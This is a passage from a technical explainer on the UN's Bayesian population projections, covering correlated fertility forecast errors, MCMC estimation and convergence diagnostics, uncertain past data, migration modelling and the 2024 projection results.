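Persistence affects the central projection as well as its interval. Before the simulation starts, the software calculates the country's departure from the curve in the last year of data and carries it into the first year of the forecast. If fertility fell by 0.10 of a child more than the curve implied in that year, the model projects further excess falls totalling 0.23 on average. This is sensible if the fast fall was real, but if it came from an error in the latest estimate, the forecast starts too low and then falls too fast. Because the annual model treats past fertility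 as uncertain, only some simulated futures begin with a departure that large.

Part of the persistence may come from the data. When a country has only one good estimate every five years and an analyst draws straight lines between the estimates, the interpolated fertility rate falls by the same amount each year within each interval. Departures from the curve then look almost identical for several years, even if actual births fluctuated. For such a country, a high φ describes the UN's series, which is what the model forecasts, but it is weaker evidence of persistence in actual fertility.

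### Shared errors and the average of many countries

None of this affects one country's interval through another country's distortions. The average over many countries is different. For N equally large countries whose errors have the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation r between every pair, the variance of the average is

σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r]

With 200 countries and independent errors, the bracket is 1/200 = 0.005. Its square root is 0.07, so the standard deviation of the average is 7 per cent of one country's. With a correlation of 0.1, the bracket is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1 = 0.1045, and the standard deviation is 32 per cent of one country's, more than four times as large as with independent errors. The 200 countries then reduce the error only as much as about ten independent ones would. Adding more countries hardly helps, because the standard deviation cannot fall below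 √0.1, or 31.6 per cent, of one country's.

A correlation this weak is almost impossible to detect between two countries, because an estimate from 11 five-year periods, the most that the UN's data then offered, has a standard error of about 0.3. A demographer could therefore examine any pair of countries, find no sign of a correlation, assume independence, and greatly underestimate the uncertainty of the world average.

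The problem appeared in regional forecasts. Fosdick and Raftery (2014), in *Regional probabilistic fertility forecasting by modeling between-country correlations*, tested the existing fertility model on the UN's 22 regions. They fitted it to data up to 1990 and forecast each region's average TFR for the four five-year periods to 2010. The 80 per cent intervals contained only 68 per cent of the outcomes, although the same model's intervals for single countries had contained roughly the expected share.

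### Which countries' errors move together

Fosdick and Raftery could not estimate each correlation separately, because only 2,775 of the 19,110 pairs of countries had forecast errors for all 11 periods. Instead, they looked for characteristics that predict how strongly a pair's errors are correlated. They considered only characteristics that hardly change over time, because a predictor such as income would itself need a forecast.

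A preliminary analysis showed that the correlation between countries depends on the level of fertility. When both countries in a pair had a TFR below 3, 17 per cent of the correlations differed significantly from zero, compared with 3 per cent when both were above 3. Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. At low fertility, the average correlation was 0.37 within a region and 0.09 between regions.

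The candidate predictors came mostly from a database of country pairs compiled by CEPII, a French research centre for international economics. Three had strong support: a common border, a common colonial ruler after 1945, and membership of the same UN region. A common official language and the distance between capitals had almost none. The final model adds up a contribution from each of the three predictors, using one set of contributions when both countries have a TFR below 5 and another otherwise. The threshold of 5 fitted best among values from 0.5 to 9.

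| Relationship between the two countries | Correlation if both TFRs are below 5 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three links | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Same region, no common border | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Common border, different regions | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Same region and common border | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Same region, common border and common colonial ruler | 0.51 | 0.13 |

The evidence for the colonial link is weaker than that for geography. The link added 0.27 to the correlation in the preliminary analysis, which used pairs with a TFR below 3, but only 0.05 in the final model.

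Correlations that look reasonable pair by pair can be impossible together. If country A's errors closely follow country B's, and B's closely follow country C's, then the errors of A and C cannot be unrelated. Fosdick and Raftery therefore replace the full table of correlations with a nearby one that is mathematically possible. For a world in which every country has completed its fertility decline, this changed the correlations very little. The procedure does not change any country's standard deviation, so the intervals for single countries stay the same.

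### The effect on regional intervals

In the same test on 22 regions and four periods, the correlated errors brought the intervals closer to their stated probabilities.

| Stated probability | Outcomes inside, independent errors | Outcomes inside, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 75% |
| 90% | 78% | 84% |
| 95% | 89% | 94% |

With the correlations included, the 80 per cent intervals contained six more of the 88 outcomes. This was not purely a test of forecasting, because Fosdick and Raftery estimated the correlations from data up to 2010, which included the forecast years. They kept those estimates because a shorter record would have provided too little data. The intervals were still too narrow, most clearly in 2000–2005, when the 80 per cent intervals contained 64 per cent of the outcomes. Errors in the curves could explain part of this. Fertility fell faster than the model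 projected in many countries during the late 1990s, and correlated random departures only partly compensate for a central projection that is too high.

How much a region's interval widens depends on how its population is divided among countries. The next table gives the width of the 95 per cent interval one period ahead, after all the region's countries have completed their fertility decline.

| Region | Number of countries | Largest country's share of women | Width, independent errors | Width, correlated errors |
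|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Africa | 18 | 26% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Western Asia | 18 | 33% | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| South America | 13 | 50% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Southern Asia | 9 | 71% | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Eastern Asia | 8 | 85% | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Allowing for correlation between countries barely changes Eastern Asia's interval, because China dominates the average and the countries' random departures would cancel little even if they were uncorrelated. In Eastern Africa, it triples the variance. That increase was still in the future when Fosdick and Raftery wrote, because many countries there had a TFR above 5, where the estimated correlations are low.

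For the world average, the correlation between unrelated countries matters most, because most pairs of countries have no link. The estimate of this correlation, 0.11, is close to the value in the example of 200 countries. But the test covered regions, whose intervals depend more on borders and shared membership, so it provides little evidence about whether 0.11 is right.

Other studies support correlations of about this size for low-fertility countries. Fosdick and Raftery cite Keilman and Pham's 2004 estimate of an average correlation of 0.33 among 18 European countries. In 2008 Juha Alho found a correlation of 0.12 between Mediterranean and other European countries and about 0.3 within each group. Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov assumed a correlation of 0.7 between world regions in their 2001 projections, without giving empirical support. Correlations between regions are not directly comparable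 with correlations between countries, because averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each country and leaves what the regions share. For example, if two regions each have 15 equal countries, with correlations of 0.20 within each region and 0.11 between them, the regional averages correlate at 0.43, which is still well below 0.7.

### Provinces within a country

Correlating the errors works less well for places that closely resemble one another. Ševčíková, Raftery and Gerland (2017), in *Probabilistic Projection of Subnational Total Fertility Rates*, compared ways of projecting fertility in 1,092 provinces and other regions of 47 countries. One method gave each region its own curve and correlated the errors. Because there were so few periods of data, they moved each measured correlation slightly towards 0.5, treating 0.5 as equivalent to one extra period. If a country had ten periods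 and a measured correlation of 0.2, they used 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23.

In simulations for Sweden, this method kept the regions closer together than independent errors did, but they still drifted from the national path more than they had in the past. A simpler method, which multiplies each simulated national TFR by a regional factor that changes slowly and tends towards 1, did better in tests on later data. Under this method, a region that starts 10 per cent above the national average is expected to be about 7 per cent above it after five periods. A shared national path brings regions back together after they separate, whereas correlation only makes them likely to have similar shocks.

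### Correlation in life expectancy

According to Fosdick and Raftery, the 2013 study behind the UN's life expectancy model found no evidence of correlation between countries' forecast errors. Its data ended before the COVID-19 pandemic, which lowered life expectancy in many countries at once. The UN leaves the pandemic years out when it estimates its curves, so its record of past errors still contains no such shared shock. If the simulations treat errors in life expectancy as independent, lower-than-expected values in some countries offset higher-than-expected values in others, and the intervals for the world leave out the risk of a new pandemic that strikes everywhere at once.

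## Estimating the models with Markov chain Monte Carlo

The UN has to estimate the curves, the sizes of the random departures and the world distributions together, because each depends on the others. In the 2011 fertility model, every country has at least five unknown parameters, so 196 countries together have almost a thousand. Ševčíková and colleagues list another 17 that all countries share.

### Why the posterior has no formula

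Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of any combination of parameter values as the prior multiplied by the likelihood, divided by a constant. The product of prior and likelihood is easy to calculate for a single combination. A program works out the curves those values imply, calculates how probable the observed changes in fertility would be under them, and multiplies the result by the prior. The constant is this product added up over every possible combination, which is impractical to calculate directly because even ten trial values for each of a thousand parameters would give 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

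Some simple models have a formula that avoids this sum. One such formula gave the weighted average of a country's own estimate and the world mean in the section on falling fertility. According to *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes*, posteriors rarely have a standard form outside textbooks. The posterior for the double-logistic curve has no standard form because the curve's parameters appear inside exponentials.

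MCMC uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the normalizing constant cancels out. The program can also change one parameter at a time. It produces a long list of parameter values, from which the analyst calculates averages and interval limits.

### One sweep of the sampler

In each iteration, or sweep, the program updates every parameter once while holding the others at their current values. Alkema and colleagues updated the parameters by Gibbs sampling, Metropolis–Hastings steps and slice sampling. SAS's *Introduction to Bayesian Analysis Procedures* traces the Metropolis algorithm to physics papers of 1949 and 1953, its generalisation to work by Hastings in 1970, and Gibbs sampling to a 1984 paper on image analysis.

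Gibbs sampling works when a parameter has a known distribution given all the others. An example is the world mean of d*, the transformed maximum fall in fertility. Suppose d* currently averages −0.90 across 200 countries, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between them. The world mean has a normal prior with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Given these values, its distribution is normal with a mean of −0.902 and a standard deviation of 0.035, and the program draws the new world mean directly from this distribution.

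The program uses Metropolis–Hastings steps for parameters without such a known distribution. In newer versions of the model, these include past TFRs, which are treated as unknown. Suppose a country follows the example curve in the section on falling fertility, and the program's current TFR values for three consecutive five-year periods are 6.0, 5.5 and 4.4. The program proposes changing the middle value to 5.0. A survey estimated the TFR in that period at 5.1, with a standard error of 0.4, and the distortions have a standard deviation of 0.25.

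| Comparison | Gap at 5.5, in standard deviations | Gap at 5.0, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| With the 5.5 expected after a TFR of 6.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| With the survey's 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Of the next TFR, 4.4, with the value expected (4.75 or 4.10) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Sum of the squared gaps | 2.96 | 5.50 |

Under normal distributions, the ratio of the two posterior probabilities is exp[−(5.50 − 2.96)/2] = 0.28. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves to 5.0 if the number is below 0.28. Otherwise it stays at 5.5 and records that value again. It would always accept the opposite move, from 5.0 to 5.5, because the ratio would be above 1. If these were the only two values, the chain would spend about 3.6 times as many iterations at 5.5 as at 5.0, in proportion to their posterior probabilities. This rule assumes that the program proposes moves in either direction equally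 often. Hastings's generalisation corrects the ratio when it does not.

The size of the proposed steps affects how quickly the chain explores the distribution. The program would accept almost every step of 0.001 of a child, but the chain would take very long to cover the distribution. It would reject almost every step of three children. In the annual model of Liu and colleagues, the program accepts around 30 per cent of proposed changes to past TFRs.

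Slice sampling avoids accepting or rejecting a single proposed step. Liu and colleagues use it for φ, the share of a departure from the curve that carries over into the next year. Suppose φ is now 0.70 and the product of prior and likelihood there is 8, on an arbitrary scale. The program draws a random number between 0 and 8, say 3. If the values of φ that give a product above 3 are those between 0.61 and 0.76, the program picks the new φ at random from that range.

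*Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (Liu and Raftery, 2018) estimated roughly 3,600 unknowns this way, one at a time. Its three chains of 12,000 iterations required about 130 million updates.

### How much the priors matter

The prior had almost no influence in the Gibbs example. It moved the estimated world mean only from −0.900 to −0.902, because 200 countries provide far more information than the prior. This prior puts the typical country's maximum five-year fall in fertility at about 0.66 children per woman, with a 95 per cent range of 0.4 to 1.2.

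Priors matter more when the data are weak or misleading. When Liu and colleagues allowed annual departures to persist, the estimated standard deviation of the new shocks fell below 0.02 children per woman. Annual changes in the TFR vary by about twice that much in stable, low-fertility countries. They suspected that smoothing of the data had caused the low estimate, so they set a new lower limit of 0.04 on σ0, the maximum standard deviation. Nigeria's projected fertility then rose and its interval widened. Both results were closer to those of the five-year model, which is reassuring about the models' consistency but does not test the forecast.

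Critics have long objected that priors make an analysis subjective, and this objection has deterred national statistical agencies from using Bayesian methods. *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* replies that every substantial statistical analysis involves choices that cannot be settled from the data, and that stating them as priors at least makes them visible. The limit on σ0 is one such choice, and anyone can change it and rerun the model.

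### Burn-in, thinning and parallel chains

The first values in a chain depend on where it starts, so the analyst discards them as burn-in. The burn-in is shorter when the chain starts close to the final estimates. Liu and Raftery started their curve parameters from the results of the earlier model, and their past TFRs from the UN's estimates.

Successive values in a chain also resemble each other, because each step starts from the last. Analysts often keep only every tenth or hundredth value, which is called thinning. This saves storage and makes the remaining values closer to independent, but it adds no information. Liu and Raftery discarded the first 2,000 iterations of each chain and kept every tenth of the rest, leaving 1,000 values per chain. *Estimating the Under-Five Mortality Rate Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Time Series Model* needed much longer chains for a model of 165 countries.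 It ran eight chains of 600,000 iterations, discarded the first 100,000 of each and kept every 500th of the rest, also leaving 1,000 values per chain.

Running several chains from different starting points makes it easier to detect when they have not yet explored the whole distribution, because their results will probably differ. A single chain may stay in one region for thousands of iterations and still look stable. Running the extra chains takes little additional time if each has its own processor.

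### Recognising a chain that has not converged

A chain has converged when its values no longer depend on where it started. The simplest check is a trace plot, which shows a parameter's value at each iteration. In *Probabilistic mortality forecasting with varying age-specific survival improvements*, the plots for British and Danish women fluctuate around a constant level, and the correlation between values falls quickly as the number of iterations between them grows. If a chain has not converged, its plot may drift up or down, or stay near one level for a long time and then jump to another.

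The Gelman–Rubin diagnostic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Suppose a country's maximum fall in fertility averages 0.8 of a child in one long chain and 1.0 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each chain. The variance within chains is 0.01 and the variance between their averages is 0.02, so the diagnostic is √[(0.01 + 0.02)/0.01] = 1.73. Values close to 1 indicate that the chains agree, and analysts commonly require a value below 1.1. If the averages were 0.89 and 0.91, the diagnostic would be 1.01.

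The Raftery–Lewis diagnostic estimates how many iterations are needed to locate a percentile, such as the lower limit of a 95 per cent interval. Interval limits require more draws than averages do, because few draws fall near the ends of a distribution. An analyst would need about 3,750 independent draws, and more if the draws are correlated, to be 95 per cent confident of finding a value that has between 2 and 3 per cent of the distribution below it.

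Another check compares the Monte Carlo error, the error in an estimated average that comes from having a limited number of draws, with the parameter's standard deviation. *Population Forecasts for Bangladesh, Using a Bayesian Methodology* follows a rule of thumb that the error should be less than 5 per cent of the standard deviation, which is equivalent to having more than 400 independent draws. Liu and colleagues print the output of a demonstration run with three chains of 5,100 iterations, which leaves 3,000 draws after burn-in and thinning. They warn that the run may be too short to have converged.

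| Quantity | Average | Standard deviation | Monte Carlo error | Error as share of standard deviation | Equivalent independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.70 | 0.041 | 0.0051 | 12% | 64 |
| σ0 | 0.056 | 0.011 | 0.0020 | 18% | 30 |
| Nigeria's TFR in 1950 | 6.28 | 0.24 | 0.046 | 19% | 27 |
| Nigeria's TFR in 1979 | 6.71 | 0.076 | 0.0080 | 10% | 92 |
| Nigeria's TFR in 2019 | 5.62 | 0.48 | 0.039 | 8% | 148 |

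None of the five quantities meets the 5 per cent rule. For Nigeria's TFR in 2019, a quarter of the draws lie between 5.11 and 5.77, and the next quarter between 5.77 and 5.92. The true distribution may be this lopsided, but chains that have settled at different levels can also produce this shape. The averages look reasonable, so checking them alone would not reveal a problem.

The annual model estimates more than 14,200 past TFRs, one for each of 201 countries in each of 71 years. Liu and colleagues found that it was often impossible to get all of these estimates to converge, so they accept a run if 95 per cent do. About 710 estimates can therefore fail to converge in an accepted run. This probably matters little if they are scattered, but the rule would also accept a run in which every estimate for ten countries had failed to converge.

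### From one chain to ten

Alkema and colleagues based their 2011 results on a single chain. For the 2024 revision, the UN Population Division ran ten chains in parallel for each model.

| | Fertility, 2011 | Fertility, 2024 | Life expectancy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Iterations per chain | 100,000 | 25,000 | 80,000 |
| Burn-in per chain | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Iterations left in total | 98,000 | 230,000 | 780,000 |

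The Division reports 250,000 fertility curves and 800,000 life expectancy curves per country, which are the totals before burn-in is discarded. It then uses a sample of the curves to simulate 2,000 fertility trajectories and 10,000 life expectancy trajectories for each country. Running more iterations makes the calculated limits of the prediction intervals more precise but does not narrow the intervals.

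The ten fertility chains provide more than twice as many draws as the 2011 run and allow the Division to compare chains. But each is only a quarter as long, and the model now has thousands more unknowns. For the annual model with past fertility treated as known, Liu and colleagues expected full convergence after 62,000 iterations per chain. Ten chains of 25,000 iterations cannot replace chains of that length, because each chain has to move separately from its starting point to the main part of the distribution. The Division can tell whether 25,000 is enough only by checking the diagnostics.

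### The bayesTFR and bayesLife software

The UN runs these models in the statistical language R, using the free packages bayesTFR for fertility and bayesLife for life expectancy. A separate package, bayesLifeHIV, covers countries with large HIV epidemics. Sevcikova, Alkema and colleagues released version 7.4-4 of bayesTFR in November 2024 (*Bayesian Fertility Projection*).

The software can choose the length of a run automatically. In the 2011 version, it starts with three chains of 62,000 iterations, tests them for convergence, and extends them if they have not converged, up to a set number of attempts. It saves the chains to disk as it goes, so an analyst can resume an interrupted run. This is useful for long runs. Liu and colleagues expect a fully converged run of the annual model with uncertain past data to take several days.

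Analysts can also re-estimate one country while leaving the world distributions unchanged. Liu and colleagues did this for Nigeria after removing a few doubtful survey estimates, and the country's estimated fertility around 1979 changed noticeably. Similarly, the UN Population Division treats places with fewer than 90,000 inhabitants separately so that their unusual histories do not influence the projections for other places.

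### Treating past fertility as uncertain

The original model treated the UN's estimates of past fertility as exact. Alkema and colleagues acknowledged that their intervals therefore described future UN estimates and might understate the uncertainty about true fertility. According to Liu and Raftery, only about 80 countries have long-standing, accurate registration of births and deaths. The other 120 or so rely largely on surveys and censuses, which often disagree.

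Liu and Raftery added a layer to the model that links each published estimate to the unknown true TFR:

y = f + δ + e

Here y is an estimate from one source, f is the true TFR, δ is the bias of that kind of source, and e is a random error with standard deviation ρ. δ and ρ depend on the source and on how demographers derived the estimate. Direct estimates use the births that women report for a given period, while indirect estimates infer fertility from other information, such as how many children women have ever had. For Nigeria, the estimates of bias and error differ widely.

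| Source and type of estimate | Number of estimates | Bias δ | Standard deviation ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic and Health Surveys, direct | 28 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Other nationwide surveys, direct | 3 | −0.60 | 0.21 |
| Censuses, direct | 2 | −0.43 | 0.50 |
| Malaria Indicator Surveys, indirect | 30 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys, indirect | 15 | 0.20 | 1.35 |

If one of the other nationwide surveys gives a direct estimate of 5.0, the model corrects for the bias by raising it to a TFR of 5.6. The corrected figure gets about three times the weight of one from a Demographic and Health Survey because its standard deviation, ρ, is smaller. That is a lot of weight, given that ρ is based on only three estimates. Liu and colleagues later set a minimum ρ for such small groups, equal to half the bias or 0.1, whichever is larger. This rule would raise ρ here from 0.21 to 0.30.

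The model then estimates the past TFRs along with its parameters. The analyst applies the rule for the end of the fertility decline separately to each simulated past, so a country can be in Phase II in some simulations and Phase III in others.

Liu and Raftery tested the new layer by fitting the model to data from before 2005 and forecasting the TFR of 201 countries for 2005–2010 and 2010–2015.

| | Past TFRs treated as exact | Past TFRs treated as uncertain |
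|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (children) | 0.250 | 0.242 |
| Outcomes inside 80% intervals | 74.0% | 79.6% |
| Outcomes inside 95% intervals | 86.7% | 94.5% |

The central forecasts hardly improved, but the number of outcomes outside the 95 per cent intervals fell from about 53 to 22 out of 402. This test was more realistic than the 2011 tests, which took both the earlier data and the outcomes from a single UN revision. Liu and Raftery used the 2008 revision as the reference for the past and compared the forecasts with the 2015 revision, so later corrections to the estimates could also put outcomes outside the intervals.

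The intervals widened noticeably for countries that depend on surveys. Nigeria's interval widened somewhat, while its median projection stayed about the same. For most of Europe and North America, the intervals hardly changed. Liu and Raftery expect the extra uncertainty to matter most for population totals in sub-Saharan Africa, where past fertility is least certain and differences in fertility compound over generations.

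The annual version at first widened Switzerland's interval too, although its birth records are nearly perfect. The program compared annual figures with values interpolated from five-year averages and treated the difference as error in the records. Liu and colleagues solved this by letting the analyst declare a country's registration data unbiased and almost exact, which they recommend for 27 countries. With this change, Switzerland's projection was practically the same as under the five-year model.

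Neither correction addresses a weakness in this layer, which measures the bias of each source against the UN's own estimates and assumes that those are right on average. Liu and Raftery defend this assumption by arguing that UN analysts often know about biases and adjust for them. They also ran 1,000 simulations based on Nigeria, in which the 95 per cent intervals contained the true past TFR 95.1 per cent of the time. However, the simulated data had exactly the biases that the model assumed, so this confirms that the calculation works but provides little evidence that the UN's estimates are unbiased. If the UN's figures for a country are all too low, the estimated biases will be wrong by the same amount. Liu and Raftery left out China for a similar reason. Many families there hid births under the one-child policy, and the UN has had to correct the figures with later school enrolments.

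### What the posterior leaves out

A converged chain describes the uncertainty about everything the model treats as unknown, but the intervals don't include uncertainty about anything the analyst fixes in advance.

| Source of uncertainty | Treatment in the fertility model with the added layer |
|---|---|
| Each country's curve and the world distributions | Estimated, with uncertainty |
| Size and persistence of random departures | Estimated, with uncertainty |
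| Past TFRs | Estimated, with uncertainty |
| Bias and error of each data source | Estimated beforehand, then treated as known |
| Ages at which women have children, for a given TFR | No separate uncertainty |
| Form of the curve and the division into phases | Fixed |

Treating the estimated biases as known makes the intervals somewhat too narrow. Liu and Raftery doubt that estimating the biases within the main model would change the results much. They also think the timing of births is much less uncertain than their number. For life expectancy, the UN estimates the curves from a single series of past values for each country, so the intervals don't account for errors in those values either.

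A more serious omission is uncertainty about the choice of model. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* describes the UN's model as forecasting the slowest fertility decline of three global systems. One of the others, from the Global Burden of Disease project, forecasts fertility from women's education, access to contraception, child mortality and population density. The UN's posterior does not include the probability that such a model is better. Running the chains for longer would not help, because it would only estimate the same model's posterior more precisely.

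Statisticians can combine forecasts from several models by giving each model a weight. Suppose two models project a TFR of 1.8 and 1.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 1.6, and its variance is 0.04 from within the models plus 0.04 from the difference between them. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.28, 40 per cent more than either model's. *Future life expectancy in 35 industrialised countries* combines Bayesian models in its projections to 2030.

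Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its posterior probability, which depends on how well the model accounts for past data. This works less well for forecasts to 2100, because models can fit the past equally well and still diverge later, as models with different caps on long-run gains in life expectancy did. In such cases, the weights depend mainly on how plausible the analyst found each model beforehand.

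## From simulated rates to simulated populations

A simulated future of fertility and life expectancy is a series of rates. To turn it into numbers of people, the UN adds a simulated path of migration and runs the cohort-component calculation from 2024 to 2100. It does this 2,000 times for each country and derives the published intervals from the spread of the resulting populations.

### One trajectory, one year at a time

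In a country where fertility is still falling, a trajectory begins with one set of curve parameters drawn from the Markov chains. The program uses these parameters to simulate the TFR year by year to 2100. The trajectory also includes a path for women's life expectancy and one for men's. The UN keeps the two paths paired, so if women's life expectancy rises slowly in a trajectory, men's usually does too.

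The program applies these rates one year at a time. In one trajectory for an invented country of 30 million people, the TFR is 3.6, and 5 per cent of this fertility occurs at age 28. Women aged 28 therefore have an average of 0.05 × 3.6 = 0.18 children each that year, so the country's 240,000 women of that age have 43,200 children. Births at all ages add up to 820,000, with 105 boys for every 100 girls. The death rates that match the trajectory's life expectancies give 190,000 deaths, and net migration of −1 per thousand removes another 30,000 people, which leaves a population of 30.6 million at the end of the year. The next year's calculation starts from this population, with everyone a year older and a new set of rates.

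In another trajectory, the TFR that year might be 3.0, which gives 137,000 fewer births from the same number of women. A similar shortfall occurs every year that the two trajectories stay apart, and after about 25 years it starts to grow because the second trajectory also has fewer mothers.

### Births by age of mother

The age at which women have children affects population growth even if the TFR stays the same. Suppose women have an average of two surviving daughters each. If their average age at childbirth is 27, annual births multiply by 3.6 in 50 years, but if it is 30, they multiply by 3.2.

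The UN Population Division projects the share of fertility that occurs at each age from 10 to 54. For most countries it takes a weighted average of two projections, one that continues the country's own trend and one that moves towards a common pattern. The common pattern is the average of 22 low-fertility countries and areas where the mean age at childbearing is between 30 and 32. The weight shifts towards the common pattern over time, at a pace that depends on when the country enters Phase III and on how its fertility compares with the level projected for 2100. Where the mean age is already above 32, as in Italy, South Korea and Spain, the Division keeps each country's 2023 pattern for the rest of the century.

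The age pattern of childbearing can therefore differ between trajectories in the same year, but only if their TFR paths differ, because the pattern has no random variation of its own. The Division cites a 2018 comparison of 20 methods for forecasting how many children women eventually have, in which this approach was among the best four.

### A model for migration

Until 2024, the UN used a single path of net migration for each country. Migration stayed near its recent level for a few decades and then, in the long run, fell to zero. No country changed from losing migrants to gaining them, or the reverse. In reality, 46 per cent of countries had switched between the late 1950s and 2005–2010, as Azose and Raftery (2013) found in *Bayesian Probabilistic Projection of International Migration Rates*. They proposed a model with the same form as the one for low fertility:

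r(t+1) = μ + φ[r(t) − μ] + ε(t+1)

Here r is net migration per thousand inhabitants, μ is the country's long-run rate, φ is the share of the gap between r and μ that remains after one period, and ε is a normally distributed error. If μ is −1, φ is 0.8 and the country now loses 5 people per thousand, the expected rate in the next period is −1 + 0.8 × (−4) = −4.2. The long-run rates come from a shared world distribution centred near zero, so the model usually predicts that large flows will shrink.

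Azose and Raftery fitted the model to five-year data for 197 countries, leaving out the most recent years, and then forecast those years. They compared the results with a persistence model, which continues the latest rate, and with a gravity model, which uses the populations of the country and the rest of the world to predict flows. Errors are in migrants per thousand inhabitants per year.

| Years hidden | Mean error, new model | Persistence | Gravity | Inside 80% interval | Inside 95% interval |
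|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.24 | 3.57 | 4.70 | 91.4% | 96.4% |
| 15 | 4.76 | 6.74 | 6.57 | 84.9% | 93.4% |
| 30 | 5.12 | 7.17 | 12.32 | 77.2% | 89.3% |

The intervals were too wide at five years and slightly too narrow at thirty, and the UN uses the model to project 77 years ahead. The errors are also large in absolute terms. An error of 5 per thousand every year for 30 years would change a population by 16 per cent. However, small countries account for much of the average error. In the 25 most populous countries, net migration averaged 1.7 per thousand in either direction in 2005–2010, compared with 5.3 across all countries.

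Wars are hard to fit into such a model. Rwanda's migration was small and stable except in the 1990s, when people fled the genocide and later returned. Azose and Raftery found that an error distribution allowing for rare extremes treated such episodes as exceptions and gave intervals too narrow to cover the range already seen. Normal errors gave better calibration but wide intervals for Rwanda in ordinary years. India's 95 per cent interval also extends to about 3 per thousand either way, although its past rates were mostly below 1, because the model also draws on data from countries with more variable migration.

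### Keeping the world total at zero

Every emigrant is an immigrant somewhere else, so net migration must sum to zero across the world. When it is simulated independently for 200 countries, the total is almost never zero. Azose and Raftery therefore spread the surplus over all countries in proportion to their populations, separately for each sex and age group. The table illustrates this for an invented world of three countries, with figures in millions.

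| Country | Population | Simulated net migration | Correction | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | −2.0 | −0.50 | −2.50 |
| B | 300 | +1.5 | −0.15 | +1.35 |
| C | 100 | +1.2 | −0.05 | +1.15 |
| Total | 1,400 | +0.7 | −0.70 | 0 |

The correction lowers every country's rate by the same 0.5 per thousand. It makes the total right but does not assign migrants to plausible destinations. If 100,000 more people than expected leave Mexico in a simulation, the correction places about 4,000 of them in the United States and 17,000 in China. Azose and Raftery expected the errors of such pairs of countries to be linked, but modeling the links did not significantly improve the forecasts.

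The UN Population Division adopted an annual version of the model for the 2024 revision. It balances the flows first among most countries, then among 12 that send or receive many temporary workers (such as India, the Philippines and the Gulf states), and finally among all countries. A surplus of workers in Saudi Arabia therefore reduces net migration mainly in the countries that send workers. The Division also splits net migration into arrivals and departures before assigning ages, so a country with equal numbers of both can still lose young adults and gain pensioners.

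Analysts intervened in the migration model for 70 of the 237 countries and areas. For some, they chose which past years of data the model used, such as 1962–1977 for Brazil. For countries with recent refugee movements, they set a year for migration to return to normal, often assuming that two thirds of the refugees would have gone home by then. For 32, they fixed the central rate for later decades, for example at −0.8 per thousand for Mexico.

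These last corrections also change the intervals, because the Division multiplies every trajectory by the same ratio. Suppose the model gives a median of −2 per thousand and an interval from −8 to 4. If an analyst sets the median to −0.5, the interval runs only from −2 to 1. The analyst may have good reason to expect less emigration, but that alone does not justify an interval a quarter as wide.

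### From 2,000 populations to one published figure

For a region or the world, the Division adds up the countries' populations within each trajectory, then calculates the interval limits from those totals. Trajectory 312 for the world, for example, is the sum of trajectory 312 for every country. Adding the countries' interval limits instead would give too wide a range. If two countries have independent, normally distributed populations, each with an interval of 40 to 60 million, the interval for their sum is 86 to 114 million, not 80 to 120 million.

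The same procedure works for any quantity that depends on age. In an earlier set of projections, Raftery and colleagues calculated the number of people aged 20–64 for each person aged 65 or over in Egypt. The ratio was projected to fall from 10.7 around 2010 to 1.4 in 2100, with an 80 per cent interval of 1.0 to 2.0. Almost every simulation produced an old population, but its size in 2100 was far less certain, at 96 to 184 million.

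The Division calculates the medium scenario separately, by running the cohort-component method once more with the mean of the trajectories for fertility and life expectancy and the median for migration. The medium population is therefore not the mean of the 2,000 populations. For example, if a country has two equally likely futures, with growth of 1 and 3 per cent a year, its population after 75 years will have multiplied by 2.1 or by 9.2, which is 5.6 on average. At the mean growth rate of 2 per cent, it would multiply by 4.4.

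In the 2010 revision, the medium fertility path was the median of the trajectories. The Division later switched to the mean, but it doesn't list this among the new features in the preface to the 2024 revision, and in one passage of its methodology report it still calls the standard projection of male life expectancy a median. The choice matters most where the simulated values are lopsided. For example, Burkina Faso's projected TFR for 2100 had a median of 2.1, but the interval extended further above the median than below it, so the mean was probably somewhat higher. If the mean was 2.2, using it instead of the median would make each new generation about 5 per cent larger.

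Means also have a practical advantage. If net migration across all countries adds up to zero in every trajectory, the countries' means also add up to zero, but their medians generally do not. The Division therefore has to rebalance the migration medians before using them in the medium scenario.

### The 2024 results

In the medium scenario, world population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then declines only slightly, to 10.2 billion in 2100. Population Connection, an American advocacy group, gives the peak year as 2084 and notes that the 2022 revision projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086. The UN's 95 per cent interval for 2100 is 9.0 to 11.4 billion, according to *UN World Population Prospects 2024 Summary of Results*, a post on the blog endtropy.

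The UN Population Division attributes 79 per cent of population growth up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to momentum, which is the growth that results from the existing age structure. It also divides countries and areas into three groups according to when their populations peak.

| Population peaks | Countries and areas | Share of world population, 2024 | Change by 2054 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
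| Before 2024 | 63 | 28% | −14% | China, Germany, Japan |
| Between 2025 and 2054 | 48 | 10% | +5.3% | Brazil, Türkiye, Viet Nam |
| Later or not this century | 126 | 62% | +38% | India, Nigeria, United States |

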